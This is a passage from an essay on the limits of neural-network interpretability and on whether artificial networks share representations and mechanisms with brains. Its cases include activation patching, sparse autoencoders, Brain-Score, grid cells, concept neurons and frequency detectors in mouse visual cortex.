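Now suppose a researcher suspects the network stores $x$ in a direction shared equally by the first two units. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 but sets the activity along the shared direction to the value it has for 5. This raises each of the first two units by 2, so the activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

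The test appears to confirm the hypothesis perfectly, although neither unit contributes to the network's normal behaviour. The patch takes information from a unit that has no effect on the rest of the network and uses it to activate a normally inactive pathway. The researcher could have caught the mistake by checking whether the second unit is ever active on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, where this check is harder because the directions span hundreds of units.

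Ablation can also miss parts that matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. One who looks for the smallest circuit will find A or B, depending on where the search begins, and can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation, because both are equally simple.

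A different experiment shows that A must have a connection to the output. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1. The same test works for B. The experiment to try is obvious in this case. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

Success in changing a behaviour is also weak evidence about where the network normally produces it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard patching method to find the layers where a language model seemed to store particular facts, and then edited various layers to change those facts. They found almost no relationship between how strongly the method pointed to a layer and how well editing that layer worked.

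### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

A description can also be accurate on all the data used to test it and wrong elsewhere. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units. On the inputs a researcher has collected, the first unit ranges from −10 to 10 and the second only from −0.1 to 0.1. A standard statistical summary will keep the first unit and drop the second, because the first accounts for about 99.99% of the variation. The simplified description, "the output equals the first unit", is never wrong by more than 0.1 on those inputs. But if a new kind of input drives the second unit to 8, the description will be wrong by 8, even though the network hasn't changed.

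Dan Friedman and colleagues found this problem in transformers they had trained on tasks such as matching brackets. They used common techniques to simplify the networks' internal representations, and the simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data. On new kinds of bracket sequence, they behaved differently from the originals. Adolfi and colleagues give a partial explanation. Finding a small circuit that matches the network's behavior on one known input is hard, and finding one that matches it on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still.

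Sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. If these all mention watermelons, they call it a watermelon feature without checking whether it responds to other passages about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature, then measured how many of them activated it too. Of 1,347 features that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 responded to half the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the missed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, so flaws in the language model's writing don't explain most of the misses.

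Only about 6% of those features did badly, which is reassuring, but Tian and colleagues had already set aside nearly 8,000 of their original 10,000, mostly because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The team also found that autoencoders with more features had lower sensitivity on average, although researchers build larger ones in the hope of a more complete description.

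### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results with methods that were common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the photographs because the researchers had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, 10,000 independent tests will produce about ten false alarms. The study became a standard warning in brain imaging.

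An artificial network with random weights can serve as a control for interpretability methods, much as the dead salmon did for fMRI. It has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned must be false. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on such networks, and the usual automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained networks. The features from random networks were less interesting, because they tended to respond to particular words rather than abstract ideas, but the score did not reveal this difference. Language is full of distinct, recurring items, and random weights preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to find it.

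*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test of probes. A probe is a simple program trained to read some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. They then calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{100 + 1}$$

where $m$ is the number of random copies whose probes did at least as well as the one on the trained network. If none of them did, $p$ is about 0.01, which is good evidence that the trained network adds something.

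Probes on every layer of the trained network distinguished positive reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The words in a review already indicate much of its mood, and a probe can detect them even after random weights have scrambled them. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The result was clearer in a third test, on a different model, where probes predicted a place's location from its name. Probes on the later layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on random ones. The control can therefore distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in its input, and it takes little compute.

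Retraining an autoencoder is another way to check whether its features belong to the network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both versions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite newer, less discouraging work, which found that individual features changed between runs but the larger spaces they covered together came back. Similarly, two people might draw different axes on a map of the same territory.

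Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't tell whether sparse autoencoders or transcoders recover them better. Korznikov and colleagues could compare the two because their readable model has known units. They scored how well each unit's direction matched the closest direction the method found, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.47 and transcoders 0.71. This favours transcoders, the method behind attribution graphs, at least in a model built to have the sort of structure these tools look for.

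Given these results, a single autoencoder feature is a poor starting point for a claim about brains. A researcher would first want to check that the feature reappears after retraining, responds to the examples it should, and does not appear in a random network.

### Lesions, stimulation and selectivity in brains

Neuroscientists face similar problems, and Hu and colleagues compare the mistakes researchers have made in the two fields. They recommend separating four questions: whether a part of the system contains information, whether the system uses that information, what the part does with it, and how the part works with others.

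How important a brain region appears can depend on how researchers disable it. When they suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing is disrupted at once. When they destroy the region, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss seems to have disturbed other circuits that can eventually produce the song without that region. Researchers who had only silenced the region would have overestimated its importance. When researchers ablate some parts of a language model, later parts also compensate for some of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs.

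Combined interventions can reveal such backups. In one experiment, mice had to remember, during a short delay, which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-preparing area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. This suggests that each side can restore the other, which experiments on a single side could not have shown.

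In brains, as in the toy network, removing a second part can repair the damage from removing the first. In 1966 James Sprague removed much of the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to things on the opposite side. He then damaged a deeper visual structure on the other side of the brain, and they responded again. The first lesion had apparently upset a balance between structures that inhibit each other. So the cats' initial blindness did not prove that they needed the missing cortex to respond to what they saw.

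The patching illusion is a reason for similar caution about stimulating neurons. An electrode can make neurons fire together in patterns that never occur naturally, and these may affect behaviour through a pathway the animal does not normally use. The experiment then shows that the neurons can change the behaviour, but not that they usually control it. Neuroscientists can reduce this risk by keeping the stimulation close to patterns they have recorded. As Hu and colleagues advise, they can also predict where and when the effect should appear if their account is right, and which signals should stay the same.

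Neuroscientists rely on selectivity even more often, because it is comparatively easy to measure. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is also easy to measure in networks. A computer can quickly find every unit that responds to one set of inputs and not another, even when the circuit behind the behaviour is infeasible to find. Lindsay's selective units, which did not help her network classify images, came from a study of the idea of a "grandmother neuron", which fires only when you see one particular person. According to The Transmitter, the units' selectivity was accidental.

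Such accidents can happen because a unit's incoming weights determine what it responds to, while its outgoing weights, and everything after them, determine how it affects the network's output. A unit can respond only to cats and still have almost no effect on whether the network outputs "cat". Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt the network's performance. Two years later, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have less selective units, and in one case accuracy on new images rose by about two percentage points.

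David Bau and colleagues, however, found units that respond selectively to recognisable objects and also affect what a network does. Electrically stimulating face-selective neurons in monkeys makes the animals more likely to report seeing a face in a noisy picture. Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which neurons to test, but researchers still need to test whether those neurons affect behaviour.

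Lindsay and Kenneth Miller asked whether this warning applies to real brains. When an animal looks for something, neurons tuned to it tend to become more active, and neuroscientists have usually assumed that tuning determines which neurons get the boost. In 2018, Lindsay and Miller tested this rule in a network trained to recognise objects and found that, in the earlier layers, boosting units according to their tuning helped less than boosting them according to their calculated effect on later layers. To find out which rule the brain follows, they proposed recording how neurons respond to different stimuli, then checking whether tuning alone predicts how attention changes their activity.

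## Whether networks and brains share mechanisms

Neuroscientists might explain a network completely and correctly and still learn nothing about the brain, because a network can do what a brain does through different mechanisms. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. A digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock, but someone who took the digital clock apart would find a quartz crystal and a chip and learn nothing about springs and gears.

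Both clocks represent the time. A representation is the information that a system's activity carries and how the activity arranges it, for instance whether the responses to dogs are closer to those for cats than to those for cars. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps that produces the activity and uses it. How useful a shared representation is depends on what a neuroscientist wants to know. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* describes neuroscientists who want to understand animals rather than intelligence in general, and for them the mechanism is what matters.

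### Prediction by other means

The philosopher Chirimuuta, in *Prediction vs. Understanding*, argues that as models of neurons have become more accurate, they have become less useful for understanding. Her first case is decoding movement from the motor cortex. In the 1980s researchers let each neuron vote for the direction it preferred:

$$P = \sum_i r_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in neuron $i$'s preferred direction, $r_i$ is its firing rate and $P$ is the predicted movement. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the model predicts that the arm will move down and slightly to the left. The model makes false assumptions, such as that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but its behavior is easy to predict. Decoders based on recurrent networks have since beaten the simpler ones on speed and accuracy, but their builders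 cannot say how a neuron's firing rate relates to the movement.

Chirimuuta finds the same trend in vision. A network trained on how retinal cells respond to flickering visual noise also predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older, simpler models could not do. She concludes that scientists can use such a network to predict the cells' responses but not to explain them. She thinks this would be true even if someone wrote out the network's full equation, because it would have too many nonlinear terms for a person to judge how changing one would affect the result.

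Her argument covers networks that researchers use to fit neural data, including those now called digital twins, but explicitly excludes networks meant to resemble the visual system in structure. She may also expect too little of reverse engineering. Nanda's addition network had far too many weights for anyone to understand it as an equation, and his group could still summarise what it did with a rule from school trigonometry. But nobody knows how often a network trained on neural data will contain something that simple.

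Bowers and colleagues object to networks as models of vision itself because networks often classify pictures by shortcuts that people do not use. In one experiment, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added pixels to photographs so that the pixels revealed the category. The networks learned to rely on the pixels instead of the objects, even when the clue was a single pixel that people could hardly see. Networks also tend to rely on texture. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin say "cat", but many networks classify the image by the skin.

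The two kinds of system also make different mistakes. Comparing how often they agree is misleading, because two observers who are usually right will usually agree. Robert Geirhos and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 90% of images, $p_e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. A person and a network that agree on 82% of the images therefore score zero. Geirhos's team found scores near zero for a range of networks, including one that ranked among the best at matching human behaviour by other measures. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images later did better, but still fell well short of the agreement between two people.

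Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks use different strategies from people, and report that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. They expect better data and learning algorithms to fix it. Geirhos found that larger training sets brought networks' errors closer to people's, so the direction of the trend seems to depend on what researchers measure. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology that researchers can extend when a particular network fails. Neither reply helps someone who wants to learn about vision from an existing network trained only for accuracy.

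### Why similar solutions might be expected

One reason to expect shared mechanisms is that brains and networks have to solve similar problems. Both have to extract the structure of the world from images and sounds, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers train networks on tasks that evolution also shaped the visual system to perform. If a problem has only a few good solutions, different systems may find the same ones. For example, Olshausen and Field's program arrived at edge-like patterns because short edges are an efficient way for any system to describe natural photographs.

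Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, told The Transmitter that once a network's design is good enough, its representations depend much more on its data and training. Nancy Kanwisher of MIT called it "astonishing" that a computer program and a product of natural selection end up with similar solutions.

But systems that solve similar problems may use different mechanisms. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with lenses, but an octopus focuses by moving the lens and a person by changing its shape. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how similar a network and a brain are.

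### How researchers score a network against a brain

Nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Researchers therefore show the same images to an animal and a network, and use regression to find a weighted sum of the units that predicts each neuron:

$$\hat{y}_n(i) = b_n + \sum_u w_{nu}\,z_u(i)$$

Here $z_u(i)$ is the activation of unit $u$ for image $i$, $\hat{y}_n(i)$ is the predicted response of neuron $n$, and $b_n$ and the weights $w_{nu}$ are chosen to fit the recordings. A common version, ridge regression, minimises

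$$\sum_i \left(y_n(i) - \hat{y}_n(i)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_u w_{nu}^2$$

where $y_n(i)$ is the recorded response and $\lambda$ sets a penalty for large weights, which reduces overfitting. The researchers then test the formula on images they held back. Because neurons respond a little differently each time, even a perfect model could not predict them exactly, so researchers often divide the result by a noise ceiling. If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.75.

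The website Brain-Score, set up in 2018, combines tests of this sort with tests of behaviour and has ranked more than 200 vision models. Its neural tests include recordings from V1 and from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway where many neurons respond to objects such as faces.

A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations in a network layer can predict the neurons' responses, but not that any single unit behaves like a neuron. Suppose a neuron's response equals $x$, and a network has two units with activations $x + z$ and $x - z$, where $z$ is some other property of the image. Adding half of each activation gives exactly $x$, so the network scores perfectly even though neither unit responds to $x$ alone. The score also doesn't show how the network or the brain computes $x$.

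Shortcuts can also produce a high score. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like cats nearly always have fur, so a unit that detects fur can predict a neuron that detects the shape of a cat. The prediction will fail only on images that separate the two features, such as a cat with elephant skin. Brain-Score includes data from an experiment that tested for this kind of difference by comparing photographs with line drawings, but Bowers and colleagues note that it averages the results over all the conditions, which removes the comparison.

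Another common method, representational similarity analysis, compares two systems without matching units to neurons. Researchers measure how much the responses to each pair of images differ in the brain and in the network, then correlate the two sets of differences. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels that revealed the category. For some placements of the patch, the network matched monkey IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. Because the researchers arranged the patches to mirror the differences between categories in IT, the result shows that a high score can be misleading, but not that high scores usually are.

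Other findings make the rankings harder to trust. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Katherine Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that very different networks predicted activity in that region about equally well after training and reweighting, even for new images and new people. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions predict neurons better, perhaps because a regression with more varied predictors can fit almost anything. Bowers and colleagues found that scores on Brain-Score's two V1 tests correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one test, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with 0.245.

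Researchers are developing stricter comparisons. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, object that the usual methods ignore the tuning of single neurons. In the example above, these methods would treat a network with units for $x$ and $z$ as equivalent to one with units for $x + z$ and $x - z$. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes work that used measures able to distinguish such cases and found that networks and brains both favour particular axes, which are similar across systems. These measures compare single units and neurons, but still in terms of what they represent. The survey also describes a proposed "NeuroAI Turing Test", which a model would pass only by matching both behaviour and internal representations.

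### The features that different networks share

If networks match brains because both have found good solutions to the same problem, then the features that many networks learn should match brains better than those peculiar to one network. Zirui Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks. Each dimension was a principal component, a pattern of activity across a layer's units. They gave each one a universality score,

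$$U(d) = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

where $r_{d,j}$ is how well the activity of network $j$ predicts dimension $d$ on new images. They also measured how well brain scans of eight people predicted the same dimension, using 872 photographs.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and barely predictable from the brain. A small number were both widely shared across networks and highly predictable from the brain, and very few were shared with the brain but not with other networks. The table shows how closely the scores for these two properties were related.

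| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with similarity to the brain | After allowing for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different designs, same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Same design, different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column is a fairer guide because it adjusts for each component's rank, which reflects how much of the layer's activity the component accounts for. The largest components are likely to be shared and easy to predict anyway. The adjustment roughly halves the correlations, though they remain well above zero. The untrained networks have the strongest correlation because random weights preserve some of the structure of the photographs, which brains also pick up. But even their most widely shared dimensions matched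 the brain much less closely than the shared dimensions of trained networks did, so learning contributes to the match.

Chen and Bonner also found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. A good similarity score may therefore depend on a tiny part of what a network has learned.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues used a different method and found a similar pattern in 162 networks (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, 2026). They showed each network 22,248 photographs of objects and used 50 dimensions to summarise how similarly the network represented them. Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal, which mostly grouped objects by concept, such as animals or food. The more universal a network's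 dimensions were, the better it predicted activity in two macaques' IT (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76).

Mahner and colleagues then split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted people's choices correctly 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is reliable but small, and neither half comes close to explaining how people choose. Even the most universal dimension scored only 0.54 out of 1 for how consistently it appeared across networks, and the researchers describe the convergence as "far from complete".

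The dimensions that networks don't share accounted for just as much of each network's similarity structure as the shared ones did. A network can therefore contain the concepts people use and still depend heavily on other dimensions. This may help to explain an earlier finding by Mahner and others in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) that people judged objects mainly by meaning, while a network relied much more on visual properties.

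Two studies link networks' similarity to one another with their similarity to the brain. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that the vision models most similar to human brains are also more similar to one another and generalise better. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues looked for sentences and images on which networks agree or disagree. Language models' representations matched people's brain activity for sentences the models represented in the same way, but none matched for sentences on which the models disagreed. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, described this mismatch to The Transmitter as a "blind spot" of the models.

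This evidence is about representations and is less informative about mechanisms, because the features most similar to the brain are the ones that networks learn regardless of their design. Chen and Bonner found them in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and in transformers, which compare all parts of an image at once. At most one of these procedures can be close to the brain's, so sharing the features does not show that a network shares the brain's procedure. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related problem. If every good system converges on the same representations, researchers can no longer learn about the brain by asking which ingredients make a network more like it. The paper argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality. If so, researchers may learn more from those differences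 than from the similarities.

Some studies have found similar representations despite differences in the organisation or processing behind them. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) reports that people's brains come to represent things similarly even though their areas are laid out differently, much as networks with different random starts do. Bracci and colleagues (2023) found that networks and people both separate animals from scenes but process the information differently. How far a network learned humanlike links between objects and scenes depended on how often the two appeared together in its training images.

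### Grid cells

Neuroscientists hoped that the first networks that seemed to reproduce grid cells would explain why brains have them, because nobody had designed the cells into the networks. May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group reported grid cells in 2005. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. The cells fall into several groups with different lattice spacings. Many theorists think they help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements.

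In 2018 two teams trained recurrent networks to do path integration. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found units that fired in regular lattices, though the lattices were square in a square room. Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, found that about a quarter of the units in one layer had triangular, grid-like patterns. Neither team had trained its networks to produce lattices, so it looked as though any system that learned to navigate would develop grid cells.

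Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022 after training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most of the networks learned to keep track of their position, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells. The most important setting was the output a network was trained to produce. Networks trained to give their coordinates did not form lattices. Neither did networks trained to reproduce simulated place cells, which fire in one part of a room, if each cell's activity was a simple hump around its place.

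Triangular lattices appeared when each simulated place cell had a narrow hump of activity with a wider, shallower hump subtracted from it. The reason lies in how strongly such a target contains waves of different lengths:

$$T(k) = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-s\sigma^2k^2/2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the narrow hump, $s$ is how many times larger the variance of the wide one is, and $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. With the first term alone, the strength is greatest for the longest waves, so the target favours no particular spacing. Subtracting the second term removes the longest waves and leaves a peak at

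$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln s}{(s-1)\,\sigma^2}}$$

If $s$ is 2, a triangular lattice built from waves of this length has a spacing of about $6.2\sigma$. A hump 10 centimetres wide gives a spacing of about 62 centimetres, and one 20 centimetres wide gives about 123. The researchers therefore set the spacing when they chose the target. Real place cells do not appear to have this subtracted surround, and their humps vary in width. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells a more realistic mixture of widths, the lattices disappeared. The networks also did not produce the several distinct spacings seen in animals.

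Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied later that year. Their 2019 theory had used this kind of analysis to predict which targets would produce lattices, and to explain why units that cannot have negative activity should form triangles rather than stripes or squares. They argued that lattices appeared reliably when the theory predicted them, and that many of the 11,000 networks had settings for which it predicted none. A study led by Aran Nayebi, with several of the same researchers, found that networks of this kind also predicted the activity of many mouse neurons that are near grid cells but do not form lattices.

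The reply convincingly explains why the networks differed, but it does not answer Schaeffer's main objection. If lattices depend on a particular target, then learning to navigate does not by itself explain grid cells, and someone has to show that the brain has such a target. In 2023, Schaeffer's group removed the simulated place cells and trained networks to give different places distinct codes and meet a few other requirements. These networks developed grid-like units with several spacings. This result supports a more limited use of networks, in which researchers state what they think the brain needs and check whether grid cells emerge.

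Most of this dispute is about representations, but there is some evidence on mechanisms. Theorists had proposed that grid cells are connected like a two-dimensional version of the fly's compass, in which a bump of activity moves across a sheet whose opposite edges join to form a doughnut. In 2022 Richard Gardner and colleagues recorded many grid cells at once in rats and found that their joint activity stayed on a doughnut-shaped surface, even during sleep. Sorscher's group found that the connections in their trained networks moved patterns of activity in much the way theorists had proposed. The networks and the brain may well share this mechanism, but theorists had already worked it out by hand, and nobody has traced the matching connections between grid cells in an animal.

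### Concept neurons

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted before surgery. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. Another responded to Jennifer Aniston. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

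In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues, including Olah, found similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to an image of the word "spider". No earlier network was known to have units that combined pictures and writing in this way. The discovery shows that a system can develop concept neurons just by learning which images and words go together.

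But concept neurons and CLIP's units probably have different functions. The hippocampus is not needed for recognising familiar people, and the patient known as H.M. could still recognise faces he had learned before surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. Concept neurons also respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is later than recognition seems to require. Quian Quiroga therefore thinks they help people form memories. In a later experiment, neurons that responded to a person began to respond to a landmark after patients had seen the two together only a few times, whereas CLIP's weights do not change after training.

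CLIP's units directly influence how it labels a picture. When Goh's team stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, the network labelled the apple an iPod with over 99% confidence, whereas a person would read the note and still see an apple.

Neurons and units also differ in how they combine concepts. Quian Quiroga's Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, and other concept neurons that respond to more than one thing tend to respond to related things, as they would if they stored associations. InceptionV1's polysemantic units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Superposition would predict this, because features that rarely occur together interfere least. So although CLIP is good evidence that networks and brains can represent concepts in a similar way, the mechanisms behind those representations seem to differ.

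### The global workspace

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic extends the comparison to the global workspace, an idea from consciousness research. Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain contains many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it wins a competition and is broadcast to all these processes. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed this into a theory about neurons. When they flashed words so briefly that people saw them only some of the time, the unseen words produced mostly local activity, while the seen ones set off sudden, lasting activity across much of the cortex, which the researchers call ignition.

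Dehaene's workspace theory is about mechanism, so finding the same information in a language model and a brain would not be enough to support it. A transformer's design largely provides one part of the workspace, because each layer adds its results to a shared running total that every later layer can read. Nearly anything the model computes is therefore widely available. To show that a model has a workspace in the theory's sense, researchers would also need to find a limit on how much can enter at once, competition for entry, and something like ignition. They could test for each by changing the model's activations. However, the theory also relies on loops between distant parts of the cortex, and a transformer's later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones within a single step. Information can return to the earlier layers only after the model has produced another word.

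Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain has such a workspace. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of the theory against a rival, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on in advance. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted another burst of ignition when a picture disappeared, and the researchers did not find it. So even a language model that fitted the theory perfectly might not work like a brain.

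## Findings in networks that later turned up in brains

Neuroscientists found edge detectors, grid cells and concept neurons in brains before anyone found their counterparts in artificial networks, so the network findings revealed nothing new about what brains contain.

A finding counts as having passed from networks to neuroscience only if researchers made it in a network first, it prompted the brain experiment, and that experiment could have contradicted it. If the brain finding is older, the network can at most confirm it. If nobody used the network finding, neuroscientists would have made the discovery without it. If no result could have counted against the idea, a match means little, because any two complicated systems have something in common.

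The ring attractor meets this standard, though it involves a theory rather than an artificial network. The theory prompted the experiment on the fly's compass, and if both bumps of activity had persisted, that would have been evidence against it.

### Fifteen unexpected units in InceptionV1

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), by Ludwig Schubert, Olah and colleagues, describes 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond when one side of their patch of the image has a high spatial frequency and the other side has a low one. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern repeats, so it is high in sharply focused feathers and low in a blurred background.

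The researchers were not surprised to find curve detectors in the network, because physiologists already knew of them in animals, but they had not expected units that respond to a change in spatial frequency. The photographs that most activated one of these units included a hummingbird's head feathers and the lattice of a microphone, both against blurred backgrounds. The unit also responded to the text of a watermark, so a change in frequency is enough to activate these units even where no object ends.

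Schubert's team then made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each of the 15 units preferred a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

The weights show how the network builds these units. Most of the strong connections come from two groups of units in the layer before, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. All 15 detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. The researchers summarised the weights roughly as

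$$w_d(u,p) \approx h_u\,s_d(p) + l_u\,s'_d(p)$$

where $w_d(u,p)$ is the weight from unit $u$ at position $p$ to detector $d$. The numbers $h_u$ and $l_u$, which cannot be negative, give the unit's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The maps $s_d$ and $s'_d$ show where each group excites the detector (positive values) and where it inhibits it (negative values). The two maps are almost exact opposites, so wherever fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it.

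A simplified detector with only two positions, left and right, would therefore calculate

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left[(H_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{left}}) - (H_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{right}})\right]$$

where $H$ and $L$ are the signals for fine and coarse texture. If there is fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, the result is (1 − 0) − (0 − 1), or 2. With the same texture on both sides it is 0. If the sides are swapped, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

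Schubert's team separated the two groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which is related to the method that revealed so little to Jonas and Kording about their microprocessor. The factorisation was more useful here, probably because the team applied it to weights instead of activity, and only to units they already knew had something in common.

The network seems to use the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, mostly regardless of which side has the finer texture. The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They suggested that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems". This gave neuroscientists a specific proposal,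 published in January 2021, about what to look for in animals.

### The two-day experiment on mice

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (*Nature Neuroscience*, February 2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues reported neurons that resemble these detectors. They wanted to know which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. This tolerance is called invariance. Hubel and Wiesel had found a classic example in complex cells, which respond to stripes at one angle even when the stripes shift slightly sideways, whereas simple cells respond only when the stripes are in the right place.

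Ding and colleagues used a procedure called an inception loop, which Edgar Walker and others had introduced in their 2019 experiments with digital twins of mouse neurons. It takes two days:

1. On the first day, an awake mouse sees 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope records thousands of neurons in V1.
2. Overnight, the researchers train a digital twin to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then use the twin to create new images for particular neurons.
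3. On the second day, they find the same neurons again and show the mouse the new images.

The twin averaged the predictions of four convolutional networks and accounted for the mouse's eye movements, running speed and pupil size. The researchers tested it on 100 photographs that they had left out of the training and shown ten times each. For 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after the researchers adjusted for how much each neuron's response varied when the same photograph was repeated.

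For each neuron, the researchers first used the twin to find the single image that should excite it most. They then searched for 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another but would each still produce at least 85% of that peak response. To do this, they minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\ 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i,j} d(I_i, I_j)$$

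where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted peak response, $d$ is the difference between two images, pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85%. The second rewards the program for pushing apart the two most similar images. If it rewarded the average difference instead, the program could produce a few clusters of near-identical images.

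The team checked the method on simulated cells whose behaviour they knew. As expected, the 20 images were nearly identical for simple cells and showed stripes in shifted positions for complex cells.

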